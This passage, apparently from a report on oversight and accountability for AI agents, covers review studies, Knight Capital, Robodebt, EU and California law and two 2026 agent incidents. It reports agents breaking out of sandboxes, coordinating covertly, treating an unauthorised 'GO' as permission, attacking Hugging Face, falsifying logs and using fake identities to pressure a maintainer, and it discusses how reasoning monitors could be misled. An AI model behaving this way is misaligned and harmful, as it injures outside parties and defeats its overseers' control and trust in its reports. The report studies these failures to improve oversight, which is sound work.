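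These figures don't show how many agents lack the controls. A company may have a refund procedure that it doesn't describe in its technical documentation, and researchers studying how well an agent writes code have little reason to discuss complaints. The 17 documents that weren't research papers showed the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the focus of the research papers explains all of it. But Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail, not at random, and one person did the main coding of the documents without an independent check.

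Shi and DiFranzo also propose following one consequential action through seven stages. In the office example, the action is the $1,900 payment to the sham supplier:

1. **Permission.** The manager authorised the agents to spend up to $2,000 with reputable suppliers. Someone needs to know whether this included paying a supplier that the firm had never used.
2. **Action.** The payment is the step that mattered, so the record has to pick it out from the searches and messages before it.
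3. **Trace.** The evidence should connect the manager's request to the payment, including who chose the supplier and which rules applied at the time.
4. **Checkpoint.** A person or a rule must be able to stop the payment before the money leaves. An approval request that arrives afterwards doesn't count.
5. **Validation.** Something other than the ordering agent's own summary should confirm that the supplier is real, such as a search of the company register. Asking the same model again isn't enough.
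6. **Recovery.** The firm tries to get the money back and buys the paper elsewhere. Simply retrying the order could pay the fraudster twice.
7. **Contestation.** Someone the action affected can demand a review. A genuine supplier that the sourcing agent wrongly rejected would need to know whom to contact and how to identify the decision, because it can't see the firm's logs.

The stages have to connect. If the search of the company register finds nothing but cannot hold the payment, the firm loses the money despite having validation. Not every action needs all seven stages. Reading a price list, for example, leaves nothing to recover.

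Shi and DiFranzo warn that users who get only detailed logs have to find the mistakes themselves, often too late to stop them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from public research collections. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response removed the error.

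Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy, so the agent would probably have repeated it. These were not deployed systems, and a language model annotated the runs. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out any runs in which an agent noticed such evidence and recovered.

### How developers and biologists check the work

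*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

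Reviewing every line took too long for many of them, so they treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the rest. The experiments on reviewing finished work showed the danger of relying on a sensible-looking process or on passing tests.

The developers checked more carefully when mistakes would affect others. One approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know how the code worked, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. They also tended to trust agents more in unfamiliar areas, where they were least able to judge the work. One had shipped a feature in a programming language learned less than a month before.

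*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports a case from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

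The lead researcher also used a simple graph to check an analysis of how flies walk. A fly's left and right legs should alternate, so if the two lines on the graph don't alternate, an earlier step contains an error. The check takes seconds, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it, and it misses some errors. One programming language in the laboratory numbers video frames from zero and another from one, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame, and the graph will still look right.

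Reading the full record would take much longer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, while answering a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The laboratory could examine the agents' work that closely because its purpose was to evaluate them. An office manager using agents to order paper would be unlikely to read a record of that length.

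Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used 163,487 Reddit posts to compile 23 kinds of failure, such as exceeding the requested scope or falsely claiming to have finished something, and showed examples to 73 experienced users. The failures that users rated most severe were also those they thought hardest to notice. Users who said they had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than those who hadn't, but this may only be because the others had missed it when it happened to them. The study recorded opinions and didn't test whether people actually noticed failures.

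### Losing the skill to review

Some of the developers interviewed already found agent-written code hard to work with. One spent a long time trying to change a font size, because they hadn't written the code and had to learn it first. A more serious possibility than unfamiliarity with one program is that people who stop doing a kind of work become worse at judging it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to supervise and to take over when the machine fails. But people keep their skills by practising, and the machine now does most of the work they would have practised on. The situations left to them are unusual and need more skill than the routine work did. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the operator is least prepared to intervene when it matters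 most. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant learned by running it manually, but their successors won't have had that experience.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of such a loss among doctors. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths in the bowel. The study compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Because the study was observational, differences between the patients or other changes at the centres could explain part of the drop.

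The study measured how well doctors did the task without AI, not how well they would catch the AI's mistakes. These skills are similar when a doctor and a program look at the same image. They differ more for a manager whose agents buy supplies, because supervising agents also takes skills that the manager keeps practising, such as setting limits and reading reports. In a large chain, nobody could take over the agents' work by hand. The manager only has to notice a problem and stop it.

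Recognising a problem still takes knowledge of the work. Of Anthropic's coding sessions that ran into trouble, 15 per cent ended in verified success when the user was an expert in the task, compared with 4 per cent when the user was a novice. A model rated both the users' expertise and the outcomes, so the figures are rough, and they don't measure whether experts lose their skill. But they suggest that losing that skill would hurt a firm mainly when something has already gone wrong.

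Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make later agents worse, because developers often train models on human feedback. If tired or unskilled reviewers approve bad work, those agents may learn to produce more of it.

Replacing reviewers with automated controls doesn't avoid Bainbridge's problem, because people still have to write the rules and test the checks. A purchasing clerk who has handled suppliers for years can say what a fraudulent quote looks like. If agents take over all the buying, the firm can turn what the clerk knows into rules, but it will have fewer people who can tell when those rules no longer work.

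## Case reports: Knight Capital, Robodebt and two agent incidents of July 2026

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital spent 45 minutes trading shares it didn't want, which eventually cost it more than $460 million. This happened partly because its programmers had accidentally disabled a safeguard in 2005 without anyone noticing. Official investigators traced the failures at Knight and in the Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt back to their origins, though neither case involved AI agents. Two incidents from July 2026 did involve agents, but most of the public evidence about them comes from the organisations that ran the tests. This section covers which controls were in place in each case, what they missed, who noticed, and who answered for it.

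### Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

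The fault built up in stages:

1. SMARS once had a function called Power Peg, with a counter that told it to stop sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.
3. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.
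4. On 1 August the eighth server read the switch in the old way. It sent child orders continuously, with no counter to stop it.

SMARS made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others. A person could have reviewed all 212 orders in under two hours, at 30 seconds each, but would have found nothing wrong with them because the error was one step further down, in the orders SMARS sent out to fill them.

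Several of Knight's systems checked orders before they reached SMARS, its order router, but nothing compared what went into the router with what came out. The account where the unexplained positions collected had a $2 million limit, which no software enforced. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed that limit within the first second. Knight's main risk monitor showed positions without their limits, so whoever was watching had to know the limits already. It also sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

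From about 8 a.m., before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

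This case does little to support keeping a person "on the loop". People noticed within minutes and had the power to disconnect the router, but nobody had told them when to do so.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident. Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, dates from November 2010 and applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Brokers must have controls that systematically block two kinds of order before they reach the market: those above pre-set credit or capital limits, and those that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier orders. The SEC requires the checks to happen this early because speed can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. Knight's router was making about 1,500 trades a second, so no person could have approved them one by one.

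The broker remains responsible under the rule even when it hands over the checking. According to the SEC's release adopting the rule, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, and surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply. *Market Access Rule*, from the brokerage industry's self-regulator FINRA, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certification.

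Under the rule, software decides on each order, and a person identified in advance answers for the software. This is close to what Kazim proposes for AI agents, and it has been US law for more than a decade. Two details of the SEC's case against Knight also apply to delegation chains. The SEC wanted a check immediately before orders left the firm, because earlier checks can't catch an error that a later step introduces. It also wanted a limit for the firm as a whole. Knight had position limits for some trading groups, but they didn't count outstanding orders. Agents that share a budget have the same problem if each one counts only the money already spent.

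The weak part was the certificate that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012, five months before the losses. It stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive hadn't noticed. Better wording wouldn't have saved the firm, though, because Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A chief executive who relies on such a review can sign in good faith without knowing whether the controls would handle a malfunction.

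Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

The firm paid $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, less than 3 per cent of what it had already lost in the market. It also had to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls. The SEC charged the firm but not its chief executive. It first charged a chief executive over the certificate in a later case against another broker. FindKnowDo's *SEC Settles Charges against Broker-Dealer Personnel for Violating Market Structure Rules* reports that this executive had signed without being familiar with the rule or knowing who at the firm was responsible for complying with it. Naming someone in advance makes it easy to find who must answer, but the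 SEC still has to decide whether that person did anything wrong.

The precedent fits some agents better than others. A broker can express its main risks as numbers, which software can compare with a limit. An office could copy the rule almost exactly for its agents' payments, but would struggle to apply it to their choice of suppliers.

### Robodebt

Australians on certain benefits had to report their income every fortnight. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from the tax office and averaged it across the year, as Information Age explains. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the system could treat the difference as an overpayment.

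Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the $26,000 over the whole year gives $1,000 a fortnight, so the person wrongly appears to have hidden $13,000, even though the tax data and the arithmetic are correct.

Logs and spending limits would not have helped, because the software did what its designers intended. The Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt described a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. By Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

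About 83 full-time staff could have reviewed that many notices at ten minutes each. But reviewers who had to apply the averaging rule would have approved most of the same debts, so somebody had to question the rule itself.

Several people and institutions examined or questioned Robodebt while it was running. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging when recipients appealed, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Those rulings decided individual appeals, and the department kept using the method on everyone else. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017. In 2018 the head of the department raised concerns with its chief counsel about whether the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*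 (2023), has a part on the lawyers, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme.

Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) has since explained why some of these checks failed. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says that two senior officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading another department in 2015 while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, the minister who initiated the scheme and later became prime minister. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC blamed the departments' shortcomings for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading.

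Robodebt bears on the proposal that people should review plans and leave individual actions to software. Cabinet approved the plan, but ministers relied on a misleading summary from below. A manager who approves an orchestrator's plan also relies on an account from below.

Victims got their money back long before anyone could say which officials had done what:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The government cancels all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister apologises |
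| 2021 | The Federal Court approves a settlement that SBS News puts at $1.8 billion |
| 2023 | The Royal Commission reports and refers six people to the NACC |
| 2026 | The NACC finds that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct |

*Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, describes the cancelled debts and the apology, and an SBS News report covers the settlement. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, the NACC at first declined to investigate, then reopened the matter after its inspector found that decision flawed because of the commissioner's conflict of interest.

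Neither official will face charges as a result of the NACC's report. The NACC found too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because a criminal court can't use key admissions obtained during the NACC's investigation. In Bovens's terms, the inquiry got people to explain themselves but couldn't use their explanations to punish them. Felicity de Somerville, who lost $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, called the outcome "grossly disappointing" (Michael West Media, *‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026). Money couldn't repair the worst of the harm. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

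Robodebt is therefore weak evidence for a responsibility gap. The software made the individual decisions, but people designed the method, defended it and, in two cases, misled others about it. Proving who knew what was the difficulty, and it took until eleven years after the Cabinet proposal.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), and meant them to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research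 to OpenAI for six days. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

The sandbox, which was meant to be a hard limit, failed because the agents discovered previously unknown flaws in a service that all the sandboxes shared. A hard limit therefore depends on the reliability of the software that enforces it.

OpenAI also had model-based checks that it wasn't using. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the safety classifiers and automatic review that protect the company's public products were not running in these tests, and neither were the monitors that read a model's reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for and doesn't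 report how many false alarms the same monitors would have raised across tens of thousands of agents.

This case comes closest of the four to a deep delegation chain, although no principal had set it up. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. METR's team sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to that coordinator.

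Authority also spread in a way that permission attenuation is meant to prevent. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover them. Another agent, which had no authority to approve this, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead.

Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to obstruct the others. One refusal can stop the work in a single chain, but it rarely does on a shared message board, because any other agent can take the job. If each of 700 agents independently had a 99 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would go ahead would still be 99.9 per cent.

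In late May a team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant that finding was. Their staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

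Explaining the incident took a lot of work. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that early accounts mentioned one or two agents. METR's team had about 1,300 records of agents' work, too long for three people to read, so the team delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 of these records. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but they show that a log is weak evidence if the agent it describes can alter it.

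OpenAI mostly set the terms on which it answered for the incident. It agreed on seven questions with METR, set the dates that the investigation would cover and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation's scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate. METR considers that no unexplained redaction affected its conclusions, but acknowledges that some of its drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. A forum in Bovens's sense can ask any question and impose consequences, whereas METR was limited in what it could ask and could not impose consequences. A court may do more, since California has sued OpenAI over the attack.

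The company quarantined the model's weights, delayed some of its training and tightened its rules for responding to alerts. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Knight had no rule for when to disconnect, so this is an improvement, but 30 minutes would still be too slow for a system like Knight's, where the episode lasted 45 minutes.

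### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. It ran an exercise 122 times, using seven models, in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of those actions.

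In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project. It also created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

To find out what the models could do, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it, but it couldn't protect people on the open internet. Nothing monitored the agents' actions while they worked. AISI had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and acknowledges that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it hadn't thought this necessary.

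The agents began taking unsanctioned actions on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's automated general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving one of its machines, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

The maintainer did much better than the testers who caught fewer than one in seven planted commands, but under very different conditions. Maintainers know their projects, expect strangers to send them bad code, and can take their time over a particular change instead of answering one prompt among dozens. This supports keeping human review for a few consequential actions, where the reviewer knows the work and can refuse. It is weak evidence about a clerk who approves 900 payments a day. AISI took limited comfort from the outcome because in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

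The maintainer also wasn't part of AISI's oversight. AISI hadn't asked for the maintainer's help or warned them that the test was running. An organisation can't count on strangers as a control, even though they may be the last people able to stop its agents.

In a later study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran versions of the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. These results suggest that software reading the agent's reasoning might have let the attack continue if it accepted the agent's account of what it was doing. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the classifier in Claude Code for a similar reason.

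AISI published its account on 4 August and notified the people and organisations affected. It also planned to work with METR on an outside review, but they had not yet settled its scope. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Responsibility is harder to assign than at Knight because AISI designed the test, while Anthropic built the model and had allowed AISI to disable its filters. The Record reported that the incident and similar ones had raised questions about liability. No rule had specified beforehand which person would be accountable.

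### Comparing the four cases

| | A warning that didn't stop it | What did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 97 automated emails | Staff halted the orders | 45 minutes |
| Robodebt | Tribunal rulings against averaging | A Federal Court case | About four years |
| OpenAI | A team's observation in late May | Hugging Face cut off access, then a security alert at OpenAI | 11 days, counting from 8 July |
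| AISI | Public doubts about the submitted code | A security alert | 3 days |

Only Knight's system was too fast for people. In the other three cases someone had days or years to act, so speed doesn't explain why nobody stopped the systems sooner. OpenAI and the Australian government had the information, but it didn't reach anyone both able and willing to halt the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call this a gap in active responsibility. Adding reviewers wouldn't close that gap unless one of them had the authority to stop everything and knew when to use it.

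Outsiders were also important in three of the four cases. Welfare recipients appealed to the tribunal, Hugging Face shut the agents out, and the maintainer rejected the code. Each had a direct interest in the outcome and didn't depend on the operator's reports. Firms with long delegation chains therefore have a reason to give suppliers and customers an easy way to report problems to someone who can stop the agents.

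The automated controls failed for different reasons. Knight never connected its $2 million limit to the router, OpenAI left its monitors off during the tests, and AISI's sandbox guarded only one side. Robodebt's software worked, but the rule it applied was wrong. A firm could prevent the first three failures with better engineering and regular testing. To prevent the fourth, it needs people who can challenge the rule and will be listened to.

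In every case, an organisation answered for what happened by paying, apologising or publishing a report. Individuals faced formal findings only over Robodebt, after a long argument about who had known what. The Market Access Rule avoids most of that argument by naming the chief executive at the start. Nothing comparable applied to the two AI tests.

### How often controls fail

All four cases are known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often controls fail. Suppose 1,000 firms use purchasing agents, and 900 of them have no enforced spending cap. If 1 per cent of the firms in each group suffer a serious loss, nine of the ten losses will be at firms without a cap. Investigators who studied only those ten might well blame the missing cap, even though firms with a cap were just as likely to suffer a loss. They would have to look at the other 990 firms as well to find that out.

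A case can still show how a failure works. An enforced limit would have blocked Knight's orders once they passed it, however many other brokers had one. But the case can't show how many legitimate trades the limit would block, or how many accidents such limits prevent in an ordinary year.

Warnings also look clearer in hindsight. Ignoring Knight's 97 emails was damning if such messages were rare, but at least understandable if staff received hundreds of similar ones on normal mornings. The SEC's order doesn't give the number they normally received.

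Some failures go undetected and so never become case reports. In another set of incidents, Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. Two of the three had not detected the intrusion when Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Known incidents may therefore come disproportionately from organisations with good monitoring, or from agents whose actions were obvious enough to trigger alerts.

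Anthropic then searched its own records for more incidents by having Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Anthropic reports that the review found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, provided that Claude recognises them. The result doesn't show how often controls fail, because many of those agents may never have tried anything that a control would need to stop.

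AISI's figures come closer to a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. But the runs weren't independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. The model's filters were also off, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. An office that buys paper through a commercial product can't infer much from the 21 per cent figure.

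METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. A failure rate would divide the number of logged incidents by the number of dangerous actions the companies' agents attempted, including those that a control blocked without anyone hearing about it. The second number would have to come from the companies' ordinary records.

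## What the law asks of those who delegate to machines

The Market Access Rule required Knight Capital's chief executive to certify the firm's controls in advance. Most organisations that use AI agents face no comparable rule, so more general laws determine who answers for an action that nobody approved. Some of these laws require that a person be able to oversee or reconsider what a machine does. Others hold someone responsible for a harm whether or not a person approved the act that caused it.

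These laws show what a court or regulator can make a person or company do. They are weaker evidence of what happens in practice, because several are very new and one of the most important doesn't apply until December 2027.

### A person who can step in

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

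- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar

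Article 14 does not require people to review every action. It requires them to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, and even there the law makes exceptions. For all other systems, the oversight has to suit the system's risks and autonomy, and the supplier can build some of it into the software. Review by exception could therefore satisfy Article 14 if the overseer can find and reverse the decisions that matter.

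The rule doesn't cover the office-restocking chain because buying paper isn't a high-risk use. It would cover a chain of agents that the same office used to recruit a receptionist, because hiring is high-risk. If an agent at depth 4 rejected applicants, the overseer would have to be able to reverse any of those rejections, so the chain would have to report them in a form that a person can follow. A stop button would also have to reach every sub-agent, including those that an orchestrator created during the run.

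The office might even take on the supplier's duties. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can count as its provider, the Act's term for the supplier. An office that assembled its recruitment chain from ordinary agents could then be responsible for ensuring that people can oversee the whole chain, even though it built none of the agents.

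None of this applies yet. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU published an amendment on 24 July that postponed them. Stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* page gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. No regulator has yet had to decide what counts as effective oversight of a delegation chain.

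### The right to a human decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such decisions if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human reconsider the decision.

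The right belongs to individuals, so a company that the sourcing agent rejects can't use it, though a self-employed stationer might be able to. Losing one $1,900 order probably isn't significant enough to qualify, but exclusion from all the office's future orders could be.

Article 22's special protections depend on a decision being "solely" automated, so a firm might hope to avoid them by having a clerk approve whatever the agents propose. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanwashing* that once a human is involved, people lose their GDPR protection and may learn little about what that human did. This overstates the loss, since people can still ask for a copy of their personal data however an organisation made the decision.

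The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an automated credit score can be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if the sourcing agent scores each supplier and the clerk nearly always follows the score, the score may count as the decision. Regulators also don't accept a token review. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* says they require a reviewer with the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

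### Green's objection

All these rules assume that people can do the job the law gives them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed the official's discretion, and the strictest required "meaningful" human involvement. Most of the research the paper reviewed suggested that people can't reliably perform any of the oversight functions these policies require.

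Green thinks such rules can do harm as well as fail to work. An agency that couldn't justify using a faulty algorithm without oversight can adopt it by promising that an official will check the results. When the algorithm goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. The official becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but here the law helps to create it.

He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone, or that they should never use them. He proposes "institutional oversight", which has two stages:

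1. Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it must justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it must also provide evidence that people can do the overseeing.
2. The agency publishes this justification, and can't use the algorithm until the public has reviewed it and a democratic process has approved it.

An office could copy the first stage before its agents start paying suppliers. The finance director could have someone plant sham suppliers among the real ones and count how many the clerk catches. If the clerk catches about one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the firm shouldn't treat the clerk's approval as a safeguard.

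Wilson and colleagues cite later evidence that supports him. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies and found that people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI alone outperformed the person, combining them lowered performance. Requiring a person to have the final say may therefore reduce accuracy. But Article 22 has a purpose besides accuracy, which is to give someone the chance to put their side to a person who can change the result.

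One reply to Green is that lawmakers can specify what oversight needs instead of abandoning it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions: the overseer needs enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. A clerk who approves 900 payments a day may have the power to refuse any of them and intend to do the job well. But 30 seconds per payment isn't enough to get the facts, and fatigue wears down self-control. More training wouldn't fix either problem, so the firm would have to change the clerk's job.

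Article 14 tries to address automation bias directly, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, doubt that regulators can easily enforce a duty to keep people aware of it. They also argue that the Act puts too much of this duty on providers, although the setting in which people work also contributes to the bias. For example, the employer sets the clerk's quota of 900 payments, and a warning on the vendor's screen doesn't reduce it.

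The testing Green wants would help, but there is no settled way to do it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system well enough. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists and that an employee attended a course, but needs an experiment to find out whether the employee would press the button in time. Even then, the result may not hold after the next software update.

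Institutional oversight has weaknesses too. The people who approve a system depend on what its sponsors tell them. Australia's Cabinet, for example, approved Robodebt based on a misleading summary. Agents in a chain can also choose or create sub-agents during a run, so reviewers may have no fixed design to approve in advance. They could still approve the budget, the permitted tools and the maximum depth.

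### Barring the excuse that the AI did it

The second group of laws doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is one of the simplest. It covers lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, these defendants can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, calls this a guardrail that will hold up as the technology evolves.

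Suppose the office is in California and sues the vendor of the sourcing agent for the $1,900 it paid the sham supplier. The vendor can't defend itself by saying that the agent chose the supplier without instructions from anyone. It can still make three other arguments, because the law expressly leaves them open:

- Causation: the office would have lost the money anyway, since its payment system accepted any supplier.
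- Foreseeability: the fraud was of a new kind that no reasonable vendor would have anticipated.
- Comparative fault: the office should have kept a list of approved suppliers.

If the court allowed the claim and put 40 per cent of the fault on the office, the office would recover $1,140. A commentary on Mondaq, *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation, so the office must still show that the vendor failed to meet an obligation to it.

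Foreseeability is the most important of these exceptions. AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but leaves it to the court to decide whether anyone could have predicted what the agent would do. A defendant can often use the same evidence to argue both autonomy and unpredictability. If judges readily accept the unpredictability argument, much of Matthias's responsibility gap could return. They may not, since supplier fraud in general is easy to foresee.

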